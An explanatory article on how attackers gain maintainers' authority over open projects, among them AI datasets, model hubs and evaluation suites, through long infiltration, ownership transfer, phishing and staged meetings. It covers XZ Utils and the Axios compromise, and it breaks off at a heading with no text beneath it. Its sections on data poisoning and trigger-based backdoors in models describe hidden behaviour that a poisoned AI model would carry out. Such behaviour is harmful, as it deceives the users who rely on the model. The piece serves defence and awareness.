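# Social engineering of maintainers of open datasets and model hubs as a way to poison AI systems

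## What can a trusted maintainer of an open AI project change?

People who build AI systems get many of the parts free from one another. They train language models on public collections of text, start from models that others have already trained, and measure the results with shared tests. Small groups look after these parts. A maintainer is a person with the authority to accept changes to an open project and publish new versions of it, which can reach thousands of users who have never heard of that person.

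Social engineering means getting access by deceiving or pressuring people instead of breaking software. Attackers have used it to gain a maintainer's authority in ordinary open-source projects. In the best-known case, someone who had contributed to the file-compression library XZ Utils for more than two years planted a backdoor, which was discovered in March 2024. Open AI projects grant authority in much the same way, but some of their files shape how a model behaves, so an attacker with a maintainer's authority could change that behavior.

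### How an open project grants authority

Anyone can read and copy an open project's files, but few people can change them. Projects usually keep their files in a repository, a folder that keeps a history of its changes, on a site such as GitHub. An outsider makes a change in their own copy and then opens a pull request, a proposal that the maintainers can read line by line, send back or accept. People with write access, the permission to change a repository's files directly, can skip the proposal unless the project's rules prevent it.

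Existing maintainers grant write access at their own discretion, typically to someone whose earlier proposals were good and who seems willing to do more. They rarely interview the newcomer, and often nobody knows the person's legal name. This informality lets volunteers keep a project alive, but an attacker would exploit it.

A project's list of maintainers may not show everyone who can change it. On GitHub, an organisation's owners have full administrative control of it, and another role gives write access to all its repositories, according to GitHub's *permissions of predefined organization roles*. Control of publishing can be separate from control of the repository. Many users install a finished package from a public index without looking at the repository, so whoever controls the publishing account can release a package that does not match the reviewed code. Programs can also act with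 a maintainer's permissions by using a secret string called an access token. A maintainer may have several of these tokens on a laptop or in an automated build system.

Datasets and models are often downloaded automatically. A developer writes the name of a dataset or model into a program, and a software library fetches the files when the program runs. Hugging Face advertises access to the datasets on its site "with a single line of code". Unless the developer has specified a fixed version, the library requests the newest one. The person running the program does not decide again whether to trust the people who maintain the files.

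Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as dangerous and searched GitHub for code that refers to them. They found references to 3,757 of the models in 5,040 repositories. They then examined 1,156 of the Python files for recurring ways of loading these models. None of the patterns they found included a check of provenance, meaning a verifiable record of who made a file, from what and by what process. Developers commonly passed the model's name straight to the loading function, and some also switched on an option that lets the model's repository supply its own code. The sample contains only flagged models, and developers may take more care with others, but a check would have been most useful for the flagged ones.

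### Datasets, model repositories and evaluation suites

The Common Pile is a public dataset for training language models. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes it as eight terabytes of openly licensed or public domain text from 30 sources. The researchers who compiled it publish it on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site where people publish and download models and datasets). Each repository there belongs to a namespace, the account or organisation name under which it appears. The group invites outsiders who want to contribute to the dataset to open an issue on GitHub, according to its *Common Pile* page on Hugging Face, but the group's members decide which suggestions to accept.

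Hugging Face's *Common Pile* listing shows thirteen team members but not which of them have write access. The hub lets organisations limit some members to read access, so at most thirteen accounts, not counting the hub's own staff, can change the files. According to Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations*, any member with the "write" role can edit, rename or delete every repository in the namespace. Those repositories include the language models the group has published alongside its data.

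A project's public history does not always show who changed what. In mid-2025 the main version of Hugging Face's *HuggingFaceFW/fineweb-2*, a training set covering more than 1,800 languages, showed one contributor and four changes, because the maintainers had collapsed the earlier history into a single step. This is normal for a very large repository, but it would also remove the easiest way for an outsider to trace a bad edit to the person who made it.

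A strong example of a model repository is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare sentences by meaning. Many kinds of search tools depend on it. Friedman reports in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that it was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in a July 2026 snapshot, with 255.4 million downloads. Each retrieval of files counts as a download, so the figure mostly reflects machines fetching the model repeatedly rather than people choosing it.

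The model is in the namespace of Sentence Transformers, a software library that began at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Tom Aarsen, a Hugging Face employee, has maintained the library since late 2023. In 2024 the file history on Hugging Face's *sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2* page credited ten contributors, and at least one of their additions had been submitted as a numbered proposal. Protect AI's *sentence-transformers / all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, an entry in the security company's database, names Aarsen as the author of the change for every version it lists. He did most of the recent publishing, though others in the organisation may hold write access without using it.

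An evaluation suite is a set of shared questions, answer keys and scoring code used to test models. Inspect Evals is one of the larger open ones, with more than 120 evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started it in 2024 with two partners, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Jay, the repository's head of technology and standards, wrote in a forum comment that Arcadia Impact maintained it under contract to the Institute, using remote contractors as developers. By November 2026 the maintainer had changed to Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, according to the project description in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). The code is still under a GitHub account in the UK government's name, so both the account's owners and the nonprofit's staff have authority over it.

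Inspect Evals now accepts pull requests only from contributors it has approved beforehand. Since 8 May 2026 it has also refused code for new evaluations, as its *About the Register* explains. Authors keep the code in their own repositories, and the project's register points to one fixed version. An AI reviewer checks each new listing for faults such as code that steals passwords. Under the register's published rules, a maintainer can waive the reviewer's objections, including security findings. The waiver is reasonable because automated reviewers raise false alarms. But these checks, like those in most open projects, constrain contributors much more than they constrain maintainers.

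### Malicious code and malicious content

A dishonest maintainer of any of these projects could do two quite different kinds of harm.

First, a trusted maintainer can publish a file that runs malicious code on the downloader's machine. Pickle, a Python format that many older models use, makes this easy because it can hold instructions as well as numbers, and the computer carries them out while loading the file. The attacker might use this to steal passwords or install other software. The model itself can still work normally, because the attacker is targeting the computer.

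The second is to publish content that changes what a model learns or how it is scored, without anything unusual happening on the downloader's machine. Poisoning, the subject of most of what follows, is harm of this kind. It means altering training data or a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want a general effect, such as a false claim that the model repeats to everyone, or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, gives the example of a system that watches a network for intruders. If attackers have poisoned its training data, the system can perform normally in every test and still let through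 traffic that carries their hidden mark.

A maintainer can also cause harm by changing the content of an evaluation suite. A changed answer key makes a model look better or worse than it is, which does damage when someone relies on the score. This is not poisoning in the strict sense, because the model itself does not change.

Malicious code harms whoever loads the file, usually at once, while poisoned text harms the users of a model that some company trained on it, perhaps a year later. Those users never downloaded the dataset and may not know it exists. A scanner can search a file for instructions that open a network connection, but a false sentence among billions of sentences has no such mark. Malicious code can also lead to altered content, because it can steal a maintainer's access token, which the thief can then use to make changes.

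Most reported incidents involving AI repositories are of the first kind. Reese and colleagues say attackers are now exploiting models that execute malicious code, while most public cases of model poisoning are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. The large counts of flagged models are weak evidence that anyone meant harm, because scanners flag files for their contents. In the data that Nguyen and colleagues collected, the flagged model that appeared most often in other people's code was one that Hugging Face uses for testing.

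### Three routes to a maintainer's authority

In a long infiltration, the attacker does honest work in a project for months or years to gain authority, then abuses it. XZ Utils is the standard example. Other people review the work, so it has to be good, and the project benefits from it until the attack. The attacker earns a real reputation, and other maintainers stop reading their trusted colleague's changes closely.

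Ownership transfer is quicker. A maintainer hands the project to someone else, who may be an attacker, and users' programs keep fetching files from the same name. Projects often change hands for ordinary reasons, such as a maintainer changing jobs or a grant ending. Two of the three projects above have done so. TU Darmstadt formally passed Sentence Transformers to Hugging Face in October 2025 (*UKP Lab transfers maintenance and further development of Sentence Transformers*, 2025), and Inspect Evals moved from Arcadia Impact to Generality Labs. Neither transfer gives cause for suspicion. The Darmstadt handover was about as safe as a transfer can be, because it was announced publicly and the new lead had already been doing the job for two years. A tired volunteer who gives a project to the only stranger offering help has much less evidence that the new maintainer can be trusted.

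In the third route, account takeover, an attacker uses a real maintainer's account or computer. This can take an afternoon if the maintainer types a password into a fake login page or malware steals an access token. But the maintainer still works on the project and may notice a version they did not publish, so the attacker usually has to act fast and accept being found out.

All three differ from what a stranger does by uploading a bad file under a new name. A stranger starts with no users, on a hub where the 200 most downloaded models took 49.6% of all downloads (Hugging Face, 2026), and has to advertise or imitate a known name to get any. Researchers demonstrated imitation with PoisonGPT, a tampered model they published under a near-copy of a real laboratory's name, hoping users would misread it. Careful users can avoid this by checking the name, but that doesn't help when the attacker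 controls the genuine project. Existing users may also receive the new version without doing anything.

### What has happened to AI projects so far

Attackers have put models that run malicious code on public hubs, and researchers have built poisoned models and datasets and shown that they work. But as of January 2026, Reese and colleagues reported that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild. Their programme had run its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

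That result is less reliable for large language models than for small image classifiers. The same programme found that methods that examine a model's weights become much less effective as models grow, and it called the security of large language models an unsolved problem. A well-made backdoor in a large model could have gone undetected.

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which someone spent years becoming a trusted maintainer of an AI dataset in order to poison it. In the nearest case in the programme's report, an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code without permission. Few details are public. The intern already had access as an employee and did not need to gain strangers' trust to get it.

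## How did the XZ Utils attacker become a maintainer?

The XZ Utils attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, did not start with maintainer access. Many of their messages are still public. Within days of the attack's discovery, Cox (2024) arranged the emails and code changes chronologically in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. Przymus and Durieux (2025) later examined 1,020 code changes and 307 mailing-list messages in *Wolves in the Repository*.

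Lasse Collin designed XZ's file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and was still maintaining the software, unpaid and in his spare time, when Jia Tan appeared. The attacker's target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH does not use XZ's code itself, but several Linux distributions, which package Linux with other programs as an installable system, had modified it to load a system library that in turn loaded XZ's. Code hidden in XZ could therefore run inside OpenSSH, and the backdoor let anyone with a secret key run commands on a server without logging in. Przymus and Durieux think the attacker chose XZ because of this connection and because one man ran the project, with about ten people active in its chat channel.

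### A helpful stranger

Jia Tan sent their first patch, a proposed change, to the XZ mailing list on 29 October 2021. It added a small file of text editor settings. A second patch a month later fixed an apparent build problem. Collin accepted the first change under Jia Tan's name into the project on 7 February 2022. Even in retrospect, Cox found nothing wrong with these early patches.

Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, and Przymus and Durieux judged that they did a reasonable job, even when the code was complicated. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky's Securelist site, puts Jia Tan's total at over 500 patches across several GitHub projects. In XZ itself, Jia Tan worked more on documentation and translations than on program code. Busy maintainers are glad to hand over such work, and reviewers tend to read it less suspiciously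 than code.

After the attack, Collin reviewed Jia Tan's changes and published his notes on the website of Tukaani, the group of projects to which XZ Utils belongs. Most entries are just "OK". Some record ordinary mistakes that Collin had to clean up, such as a memory leak or clumsy logic. He also recalls minor arguments in which Jia Tan "kept insisting" on some additions that Collin thought useless, "so eventually I gave in". The additions were harmless, and maintainers often give way to persistent colleagues.

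Investigators confirmed eight malicious commits (recorded changes to the repository), all from 2024. For more than two years before that, even a perfect reviewer would have found nothing to reject. Przymus and Durieux point to Jia Tan's unusual time investment and rapidly changing expertise as possible warning signs, but concede that keen, skilled newcomers often show the same signs.

### The complaints of spring 2022

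In late April 2022 someone calling themselves Jigar Kumar began to complain on the mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches had still not been merged. Collin had already merged four others. On 19 May a second newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow. He wrote that his "resources are too limited" and that Jia Tan, who had been helping him off the list, might have a bigger role in future.

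The messages to Collin then became harsher. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote on 7 June. Collin answered the next day that he had not lost interest, but "my ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health problems. He added that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". A week later Kumar accused him of choking the project. On 21 June Ens offered sympathy for Collin's illness and, in the same message, cited it as a reason for him to hand over part of the work. By 29 June Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

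To Collin, two apparently unconnected users were making the same demand, and Jia Tan, who had already proved useful, was available to meet it. Jia Tan never had to ask for authority in public or be rude to anyone. The complainers also described a volunteer's slow pace as a wrong done to "the community", which is hard for a conscientious person to dismiss, and they continued after Collin told them he was ill.

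The effect of the pressure is less clear than most retellings suggest. Cox writes, "It worked." But Collin had named Jia Tan as a likely successor on 19 May, before the harshest emails, and Jia Tan's private help had begun even earlier. That help probably made Jia Tan the obvious candidate, and the complaints probably brought the handover forward. Corbet (2024), in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, doubts that exhaustion is the whole explanation. Corbet argues that paid and rested maintainers also welcome outside help, and that a patient attacker has a good chance of winning trust in many important projects.

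The private conversations would settle some of this, but they are not public. Przymus and Durieux did not have them or a complete record of the project's chat channel. Collin has promised an article on how the backdoor got into the releases, but he says on Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024) page that it is taking much longer than he expected.

### From helper to co-maintainer

Jia Tan became a maintainer gradually. In September 2022 their replies on the mailing list began to show that they knew the release plans. On 30 November Collin changed the address for bug reports from his own to one that forwarded to both him and Jia Tan. On 30 December Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly into the repository, which is the first firm evidence in Cox's timeline that they had write access.

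Cox dates Jia Tan's first release to 18 March 2023, when version 5.4.2 came out. According to Collin, Jia Tan signed that version's tag in the repository, but Collin made and signed the archive that users downloaded. Jia Tan's first archive in the 5.4 series was for the next version, 5.4.3. The distinction matters because Jia Tan later used the release archive to deliver the code that activated the backdoor.

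Two days after that release, Jia Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz to receive its reports on XZ. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source programs by feeding them malformed data. In January 2024, Jia Tan moved the project's website to GitHub, where they could edit it. By then they were handling users' questions, release announcements and many of the bug reports. Jia Tan was therefore well placed to hear first about any fault someone noticed in a new version, and to supply an explanation.

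Accounts disagree on who set up the project's GitHub organisation. Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan created it in December 2022 and so owned it, while Cox writes that Jia Tan joined it that October. Either way, Jia Tan did not have full control of the project. Only Collin had access to the main website and to the project's older repositories on his own server, and he kept reading and correcting Jia Tan's work to the end.

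Some of these steps also look more sinister in hindsight than they were. Corbet counts a change to the project's security policy as an attempt to limit disclosure of faults. According to Collin's notes, he had asked Jia Tan to simplify the project's other reporting forms, and simplifying the policy seemed reasonable too. They did disagree about how long people should keep a reported flaw secret, with Collin thinking 21 to 30 days was enough and Jia Tan wanting to keep 90.

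### Why reviewers missed the backdoor

Another unknown contributor laid part of the groundwork. In June 2023 an account in the name of Hans Jansen submitted a change that let XZ pick the fastest version of a calculation when a program starts. Collin reworked it and Jia Tan merged it. The backdoor later used this mechanism to start running. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the change was an honest improvement, but the same account promoted the infected version in March 2024.

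On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the hidden code to the repository inside files that looked like test samples. Testing a compression program requires compressed files, including damaged ones, to check that it handles them properly. These files are binary, so a reviewer who opens one sees meaningless bytes. A note written long before Jia Tan joined the project explained that people had made many of the samples by hand and that there was no source that was easier to read. Collin adds that the test script automatically picks up every file in the folder, so new samples needed no further explanation.

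The hidden code did nothing until an altered build script extracted it and built it into the library. Jia Tan kept that script out of the public repository and included it only in the release archive for version 5.6.0, published on 24 February. Distributions built their packages from the release archives, which routinely contain generated scripts that are missing from the repository. Anyone reading the repository saw the hidden code only as odd but inert test data. To find the step that extracted it, they had to spot a few changed lines in the archive's build script, a type of script that hardly anyone reads.

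Before the release of XZ Utils 5.4.5, Collin noticed that Jia Tan's archive recorded the wrong file owners and permissions. Jia Tan would not admit to a simple mistake, so Collin compared the archive with one he had built himself. He found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The same comparison on 5.6.0 should have revealed the altered script.

But one piece of sabotage was in plain text. A stray full stop in a build file silently disabled the check for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can do. The change came from a colleague Collin trusted, and the project's history lists Collin as the committer. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the error, and Collin's own review found no sign that anyone had forged his name.

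This matters for AI projects because much of what they publish is more like the test samples than like source code. Reviewers can't understand a model's weights by reading them, and eight terabytes of text is too much for anyone to read.

### Five weeks to discovery

Jia Tan now needed distributions to adopt the new version, but early in March testers at Red Hat, which sponsors the Fedora distribution, started to see memory errors caused by the backdoor. The backdoor reached OpenSSH through a system library, and on 5 March that library's developers merged a change to stop loading XZ automatically, which would apparently have closed the route. Cox passes on another researcher's guess that the attacker had rushed because of advance word of the change. On 9 March Jia Tan released version 5.6.1, with a repaired backdoor and a false explanation of what had gone wrong.

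Unknown accounts then applied pressure again, as in 2022, this time to Linux distributions. On 25 March 2024 Hans Jansen asked Debian, one of the largest distributions, to adopt version 5.6.1, and two more unknown accounts supported the request within about a day. When a Debian developer questioned the procedure, one of them replied, "can this just be fixed?" Debian adopted the new version on 27 March. The attacker also wrote to a Fedora packager, using the Jia Tan name.

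Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins were using too much processing power on a test version of Debian. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that a failed login had slowed from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, because the backdoor searched slowly through the program's memory each time. Freund also remembered odd memory errors from previous weeks. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the fault to XZ's release archive. He warned Debian privately on 28 March 2024 and published his findings the next day.

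Freund considered whether someone had broken into Jia Tan's computer, which would have made the attack an account takeover. He thought this less likely than Jia Tan being involved, since Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several public lists over those weeks.

Freund, an outsider looking into a performance problem, caught the backdoor that the project's own checks had missed. Much of this was luck. Corbet also gives some credit to open development, because Freund could trace the fault through other people's code until he understood it. Better-written malicious code might have run fast enough that nobody looked.

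The infected versions had reached Debian's testing and unstable branches, Fedora's development version, the Fedora 40 beta, and openSUSE Tumbleweed, a distribution that updates continuously instead of in big releases. Most of these were pre-release systems, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. The next stable versions of Debian and Red Hat's commercial Linux were weeks or months away.

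### What was left behind

Old copies of the infected version remained after it was removed from new downloads. Developers often distribute software as container images, which are frozen snapshots of a system with everything a program needs. *Persistent Risk*, published by the security company Binarly in August 2025, reported that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub, the main public site for such images, still contained the backdoor. Images that other people had built on top of these brought the total to more than 35. Four of the derived images were the latest version available, so a user who requested the newest version would have received the backdoor.

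The real count is unknown because Binarly looked only at Debian-based images in a hand-compiled list of repositories, on a site with nearly 12 million repositories. It asked Debian's maintainers to take their images down, but they left them up and said people should use current ones. The danger is limited, since an attacker would need the secret key and a network connection to a container running the login service. Still, a bad version remained available well over a year after its discovery, which was one of the most widely reported in open-source security. A poisoned dataset could persist in the same way, in private copies and in models already trained on it.

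GitHub suspended both XZ maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April 2024. He spent the next two months on his review and published clean releases on 29 May. The archives that Jia Tan made before version 5.6.0 turned out to contain no malicious content. Collin removed the start-up mechanism that Hans Jansen contributed, but left the eight malicious commits in the project's history, where they are harmless without the missing script.

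Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people who took part in the project in some way after the disclosure, only five of whom had been active in the months before it. They also report that a long-standing contributor became the project's second main maintainer. However, the AUTHORS file of XZ Utils names Collin as the only current maintainer, and the contact section of the README lists him as lead maintainer. The commit log in *Compare commits* shows that he prepared version 5.8.2 in December 2025. The Java version that Ens had complained about is also still active, with a release in March 2026.

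The primary repositories are still on GitHub, but according to Tukaani's *XZ data compression* page, they now have mirrors on a second hosting site and on Collin's own server. The bug-report address stopped forwarding to Jia Tan the day after the disclosure, and Collin has permanently retired the web address that pointed to the pages Jia Tan controlled. He has accepted donations since January 2025. These repairs are sensible, but XZ appears to depend heavily on one person again, and any successor will have to earn his trust.

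### Who was Jia Tan?

Nobody has publicly identified the person or people behind the attack. In *Half a Second*, a book about the case, Mastronardi (2026) argues that they may never be identified. Corbet infers from the attacker's patience and the technical quality of the attack that considerable resources were behind it, and considers state backing a reasonable guess.

Investigators have tried to learn more about Jia Tan from the working hours and time zones recorded with each commit, but this evidence is weak. Collin explains that he and Jia Tan sometimes agreed to commit work under each other's names, and that ordinary editing tools reset the recorded times. *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Nossum, 2024) quotes a similar objection from the developer Joey Hess, that Collin had committed many of the changes in the time zones that investigators treated as clues.

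The malicious commits fall outside Jia Tan's usual hours, which could mean that a second person made them or that the first was in a rush. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) sorted Jia Tan's GitHub messages by features such as sentence length and tone. The messages separated best into two groups, and the paper suggests that two people might have shared the account. However, one person's writing can also fall into two groups, for instance if they write both tidy announcements and irritable replies. The AUTHORS file lists Jia Tan with "the team behind him" but contains no evidence for a team.

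The complainers are a separate puzzle. Their email addresses turned up nowhere else online, not even in leaked data. Securelist noticed similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages of Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* adds that, where the complainers used the encrypted service Proton Mail, their encryption keys dated from the day of their first posts or a few days earlier. (A user can make a new key for an old address, so the accounts may have been older.)

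This evidence makes sockpuppets, false identities run by someone who also acts under other names, the most likely explanation for Kumar and Ens, but does not prove it. Securelist does not rule out that Jia Tan earned the role honestly, the complaints were coincidental, and a small team gained control of Jia Tan only in early 2024. That is hard to reconcile with how little trace Jia Tan left outside their technical work. Eight new people joined the mailing list during the months of pressure, and six of them were active only then, but only two of the eight pressed Collin to do more. Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between any of the accounts, and some of the eight may simply have wanted a bug fixed.

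## By what other routes have attackers obtained maintainers' authority?

Most attackers who obtain a maintainer's authority get it much faster than Jia Tan did, often in days or weeks. Many documented cases involve npm, the public index from which JavaScript developers install ready-made pieces of code called packages. These packages depend on one another, and an install command often fetches the newest version automatically. An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package can therefore reach thousands of machines before anyone has read the new code.

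### Asking for the project

In 2018 a user called right9ctrl obtained full publishing rights to event-stream, an npm package for processing data as it arrives, from its maintainer, Dominic Tarr. According to OpenSourceMalware's *The Social Engineering Playbook Attackers Use to Target OSS Maintainers*, right9ctrl read the project's discussions back to 2015, found a feature that Tarr had said he was open to, and offered to help build it. Tarr wrote afterwards that once the fun has gone, "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package".

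Right9ctrl then released malicious code that became active only inside Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet. The code had nearly 8 million downloads before anyone discovered it, but it would have done nothing on almost all of the machines that downloaded it. A developer who tested the package in any program other than Copay would have seen it work normally, and a backdoor in a model is hard to find for the same reason.

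OpenSourceMalware calls the takeover of Dominic Tarr's event-stream package a compressed version of the XZ Utils attack. Lasse Collin told the XZ mailing list he had not lost interest, so Jia Tan had to work beside him for years. But Tarr was burnt out, and a single well-chosen offer seems to have been enough to persuade him to hand over control.

Sometimes the attacker buys the project. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (Valsorda, 2025) includes the case of polyfill.io, a service that supplied code to other people's websites. The attacker bought its domain name and its GitHub organisation. Websites that loaded code from the domain then loaded whatever the new owner put there.

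### The alert of April 2024

About two weeks after Andres Freund exposed the XZ backdoor, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warned that other projects might be facing the same kind of attack. According to OpenSourceMalware, people had tried to infiltrate several JavaScript projects at once, using overlapping GitHub accounts and coordinated pressure. The projects caught some of these attempts before giving anyone access.

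This is weaker evidence than a backdoor, since pushy strangers are common in open source. But the overlapping accounts are hard to explain innocently, and if the foundations were right, XZ Utils was one of several targets of this kind of pressure.

OpenSourceMalware recommends being suspicious of urgency, flattery and offers of help. Its warning signs include newcomers who push hard for maintainer access early on, messages that threaten to lock an account, and requests to run code as part of a collaboration or an interview. The advice would have helped against Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, who complained loudly about XZ's slow progress. It is less useful against someone like right9ctrl, who offered to build a feature, because most honest contributors begin the same way.

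### A false administrative request

In July 2025 an attacker gained access to the npm package "is" through a former maintainer's account. After taking over the account, the attacker wrote to the package's primary maintainer, Jordan Harband, claiming that npm had wrongly removed it from the project. Harband was annoyed that npm would remove an owner without telling the others, and he added the account back. He later said that his irritation had made him easier to fool.

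Harband was using his own account properly, so no login check would have stopped him. He had no particular reason to doubt the request, since it came in the name of someone who had worked on the package. He could have caught the deception by contacting the former maintainer some other way, such as by phone.

OpenSourceMalware adds that npm's rules made such attacks harder to contain. As of early 2026, anyone with a logged-in session could change the account's email address, create new access tokens or switch off two-factor authentication without typing the password again. (Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a short-lived code from a phone.)

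### Phishing

In phishing, an attacker poses as a trusted sender to collect someone's login details. In September 2025, attackers impersonating npm's support team emailed Josh Junon, a maintainer known online as Qix, and threatened to lock his account temporarily unless he updated his two-factor authentication. The email linked to a fake login page that captured his username, his password and the current code from his authentication app, which the attackers used before it expired.

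Attackers tricked Junon with an email that used a domain they had registered three days earlier. He maintained chalk and debug, two small packages that a great many other programs use, and the attackers published versions containing malware to steal cryptocurrency. Junon said he should have spotted the trick but had been multitasking in a stressful week.

Two months earlier, a phisher had needed only an access token. The maintainer of eslint-config-prettier, a package of settings for code-checking tools, lost one after clicking a link to a site whose address differed from npm's by one letter. The attacker used the token to publish four malicious versions of the package without touching the project's GitHub repository.

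Phishers have also become more selective. In *a phishy case study*, a speaker from the Rust Foundation recalls that attackers used to email everyone whose address they could find, but the recent messages went to owners of the most popular packages, roughly the top 1%. Each victim is more useful to the attacker, and fewer people receive the message and report it.

### The Axios attack

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web. Google's report *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) says its two release lines normally have over 100 million and 83 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of both lines from the account of the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman.

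Saayman described what had happened in a public post-mortem, and Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, copied the main parts to a security mailing list. About two weeks before the release, someone contacted Saayman posing as the founder of a real company, having copied the founder's likeness and the company's identity. They invited him to a workspace on the chat service Slack that had the company's branding and a plausible name. Its channels contained LinkedIn posts, and the workspace included what Saayman presumes were fake profiles of the company's staff and of other open-source maintainers.

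The attackers then scheduled a video call on Microsoft Teams, which several people seemed to attend. Saayman saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the missing item. It was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. "Everything was extremely well co-ordinated looked legit," he wrote.

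The timing of the request probably mattered as much as the staged setting. In *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, the programmer Willison (2026) writes that he often has to install meeting software at the last moment and clicks "yes" to everything to avoid being late. The apparent presence of other maintainers would also have been reassuring, because it suggested that people Saayman respected had already checked the company.

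Saayman had two-factor authentication switched on, but the attacker controlled his computer, and so could act through accounts that were already logged in and copy any access tokens stored there. In the first hours, Saayman could not explain the break-in and guessed that the attacker had used one of his recovery codes.

### Three hours in the index

The attackers added one malicious package to the list of other packages that npm installs along with Axios, and left Axios's own code unchanged. They had put a harmless version of that package on npm about 18 hours earlier. *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*, a summary from the United Nations University, explains that they did this to avoid the alarms that security scanners raise over brand-new packages.

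The first malicious release of Axios appeared at 00:21 UTC and the second at about 01:00. By then, according to Saayman's timeline, outsiders had begun to detect the attack. People reported it on the project's GitHub page, and the attacker used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) records that a researcher from the security company StepSecurity had to file the warning three times before one stayed up.

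Another Axios maintainer, known as DigitalBrainJS, noticed and tried to help. But Saayman's account had higher permissions, so DigitalBrainJS could not remove it from the project or stop the attacker from undoing repairs. At 01:38 DigitalBrainJS proposed a change to mark the bad versions as unsafe, told other users about the deleted warnings, and contacted npm. Npm removed the malicious versions at about 03:15 by Saayman's timeline, or 03:40 by Datadog's, after they had been available for roughly three hours.

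npm's public records contained clues to the attack. The previous version in the main release line had come from an automated publishing process linked to the GitHub repository, while the malicious one came directly from Saayman's account. The account's email address had also changed to a Proton Mail address. Axios had set up the automated process for its main release line but still relied on a long-lived access token for its older release line. UNU, citing the security company Huntress, says that in practice the main line's process also used such a token.

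Nobody has a full count of the victims. Huntress saw at least 135 computers on the networks it monitors contact the attackers' server, the first only 89 seconds after the release. An automated system had probably fetched the update, since a person could hardly have reacted so fast. The weekly download figures greatly overstate how many people the attack reached, because the bad version was available for only three hours, less than 2% of a week, and projects that specify a fixed version would not have received it.

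The attackers also made mistakes. Datadog found that the Windows malware installed itself but never started its main function, and that the Linux malware crashed in automated build systems that install many packages. But the Linux version sent the attackers a listing of the victim's files before crashing. The Windows version downloaded its script again at each login, so the attackers could have supplied a corrected one. Google's researchers warned that hundreds of thousands of stolen passwords and tokens might be circulating after this and other recent attacks, which would make further takeovers easier.

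Larsen and colleagues attribute the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea and active since at least 2018. The malware was an updated version of a program the group had used before, and the attackers' server had connections from a network address that the group had also used. Other groups can copy or buy malware, but the two kinds of evidence together make a fairly strong case. Microsoft separately attributes the attack to Sapphire Sleet, its name for a North Korean group that overlaps with UNC1069.

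### The maintainers who refused

In April 2026 The Hacker News reported that, besides Saayman, the attackers had approached several other maintainers whose packages run on Node.js, the software that most npm packages use. The targets included the creators of the widely used packages Lodash and dotenv, and Jordan Harband, whom another attacker had deceived the previous summer. These attempts failed, and two of the maintainers described in detail how they were approached.

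Pelle Wessman, who maintains the testing tool Mocha, received an invitation to record a podcast. The attackers sent him a link to an imitation of a real recording site, where an error message prompted him to download an app. When he refused, they asked him to run a command on his computer instead. He refused again, and they deleted the conversation and cut off contact.

The attackers first contacted Jean Burellier, who works on Node.js itself, through LinkedIn. They invited him to two Slack workspaces and put him in a private channel where he could see no other members. A fake Teams page then prompted him to install an update. After Burellier declined and suggested another time for the call, the attackers removed him from the workspaces and deleted the messages.

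Declining to install something at a stranger's request was enough to protect both men, even though they had already accepted the false story about the company or the podcast. The failures set the attackers back little, since they could try the same method on the next maintainer.

Attackers continued to approach maintainers after the Axios attack became public. Matteo Collina, the lead maintainer of the web framework Fastify, nearly fell for a Slack message on 2 April, according to Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating*. The article also reports a new OpenSSF warning that unknown attackers were impersonating a well-known Linux Foundation community leader on Slack. They sent developers a link to a fake Google login page and then asked them to install a certificate that would have let the attackers read their encrypted traffic.

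### The campaign against Rust maintainers

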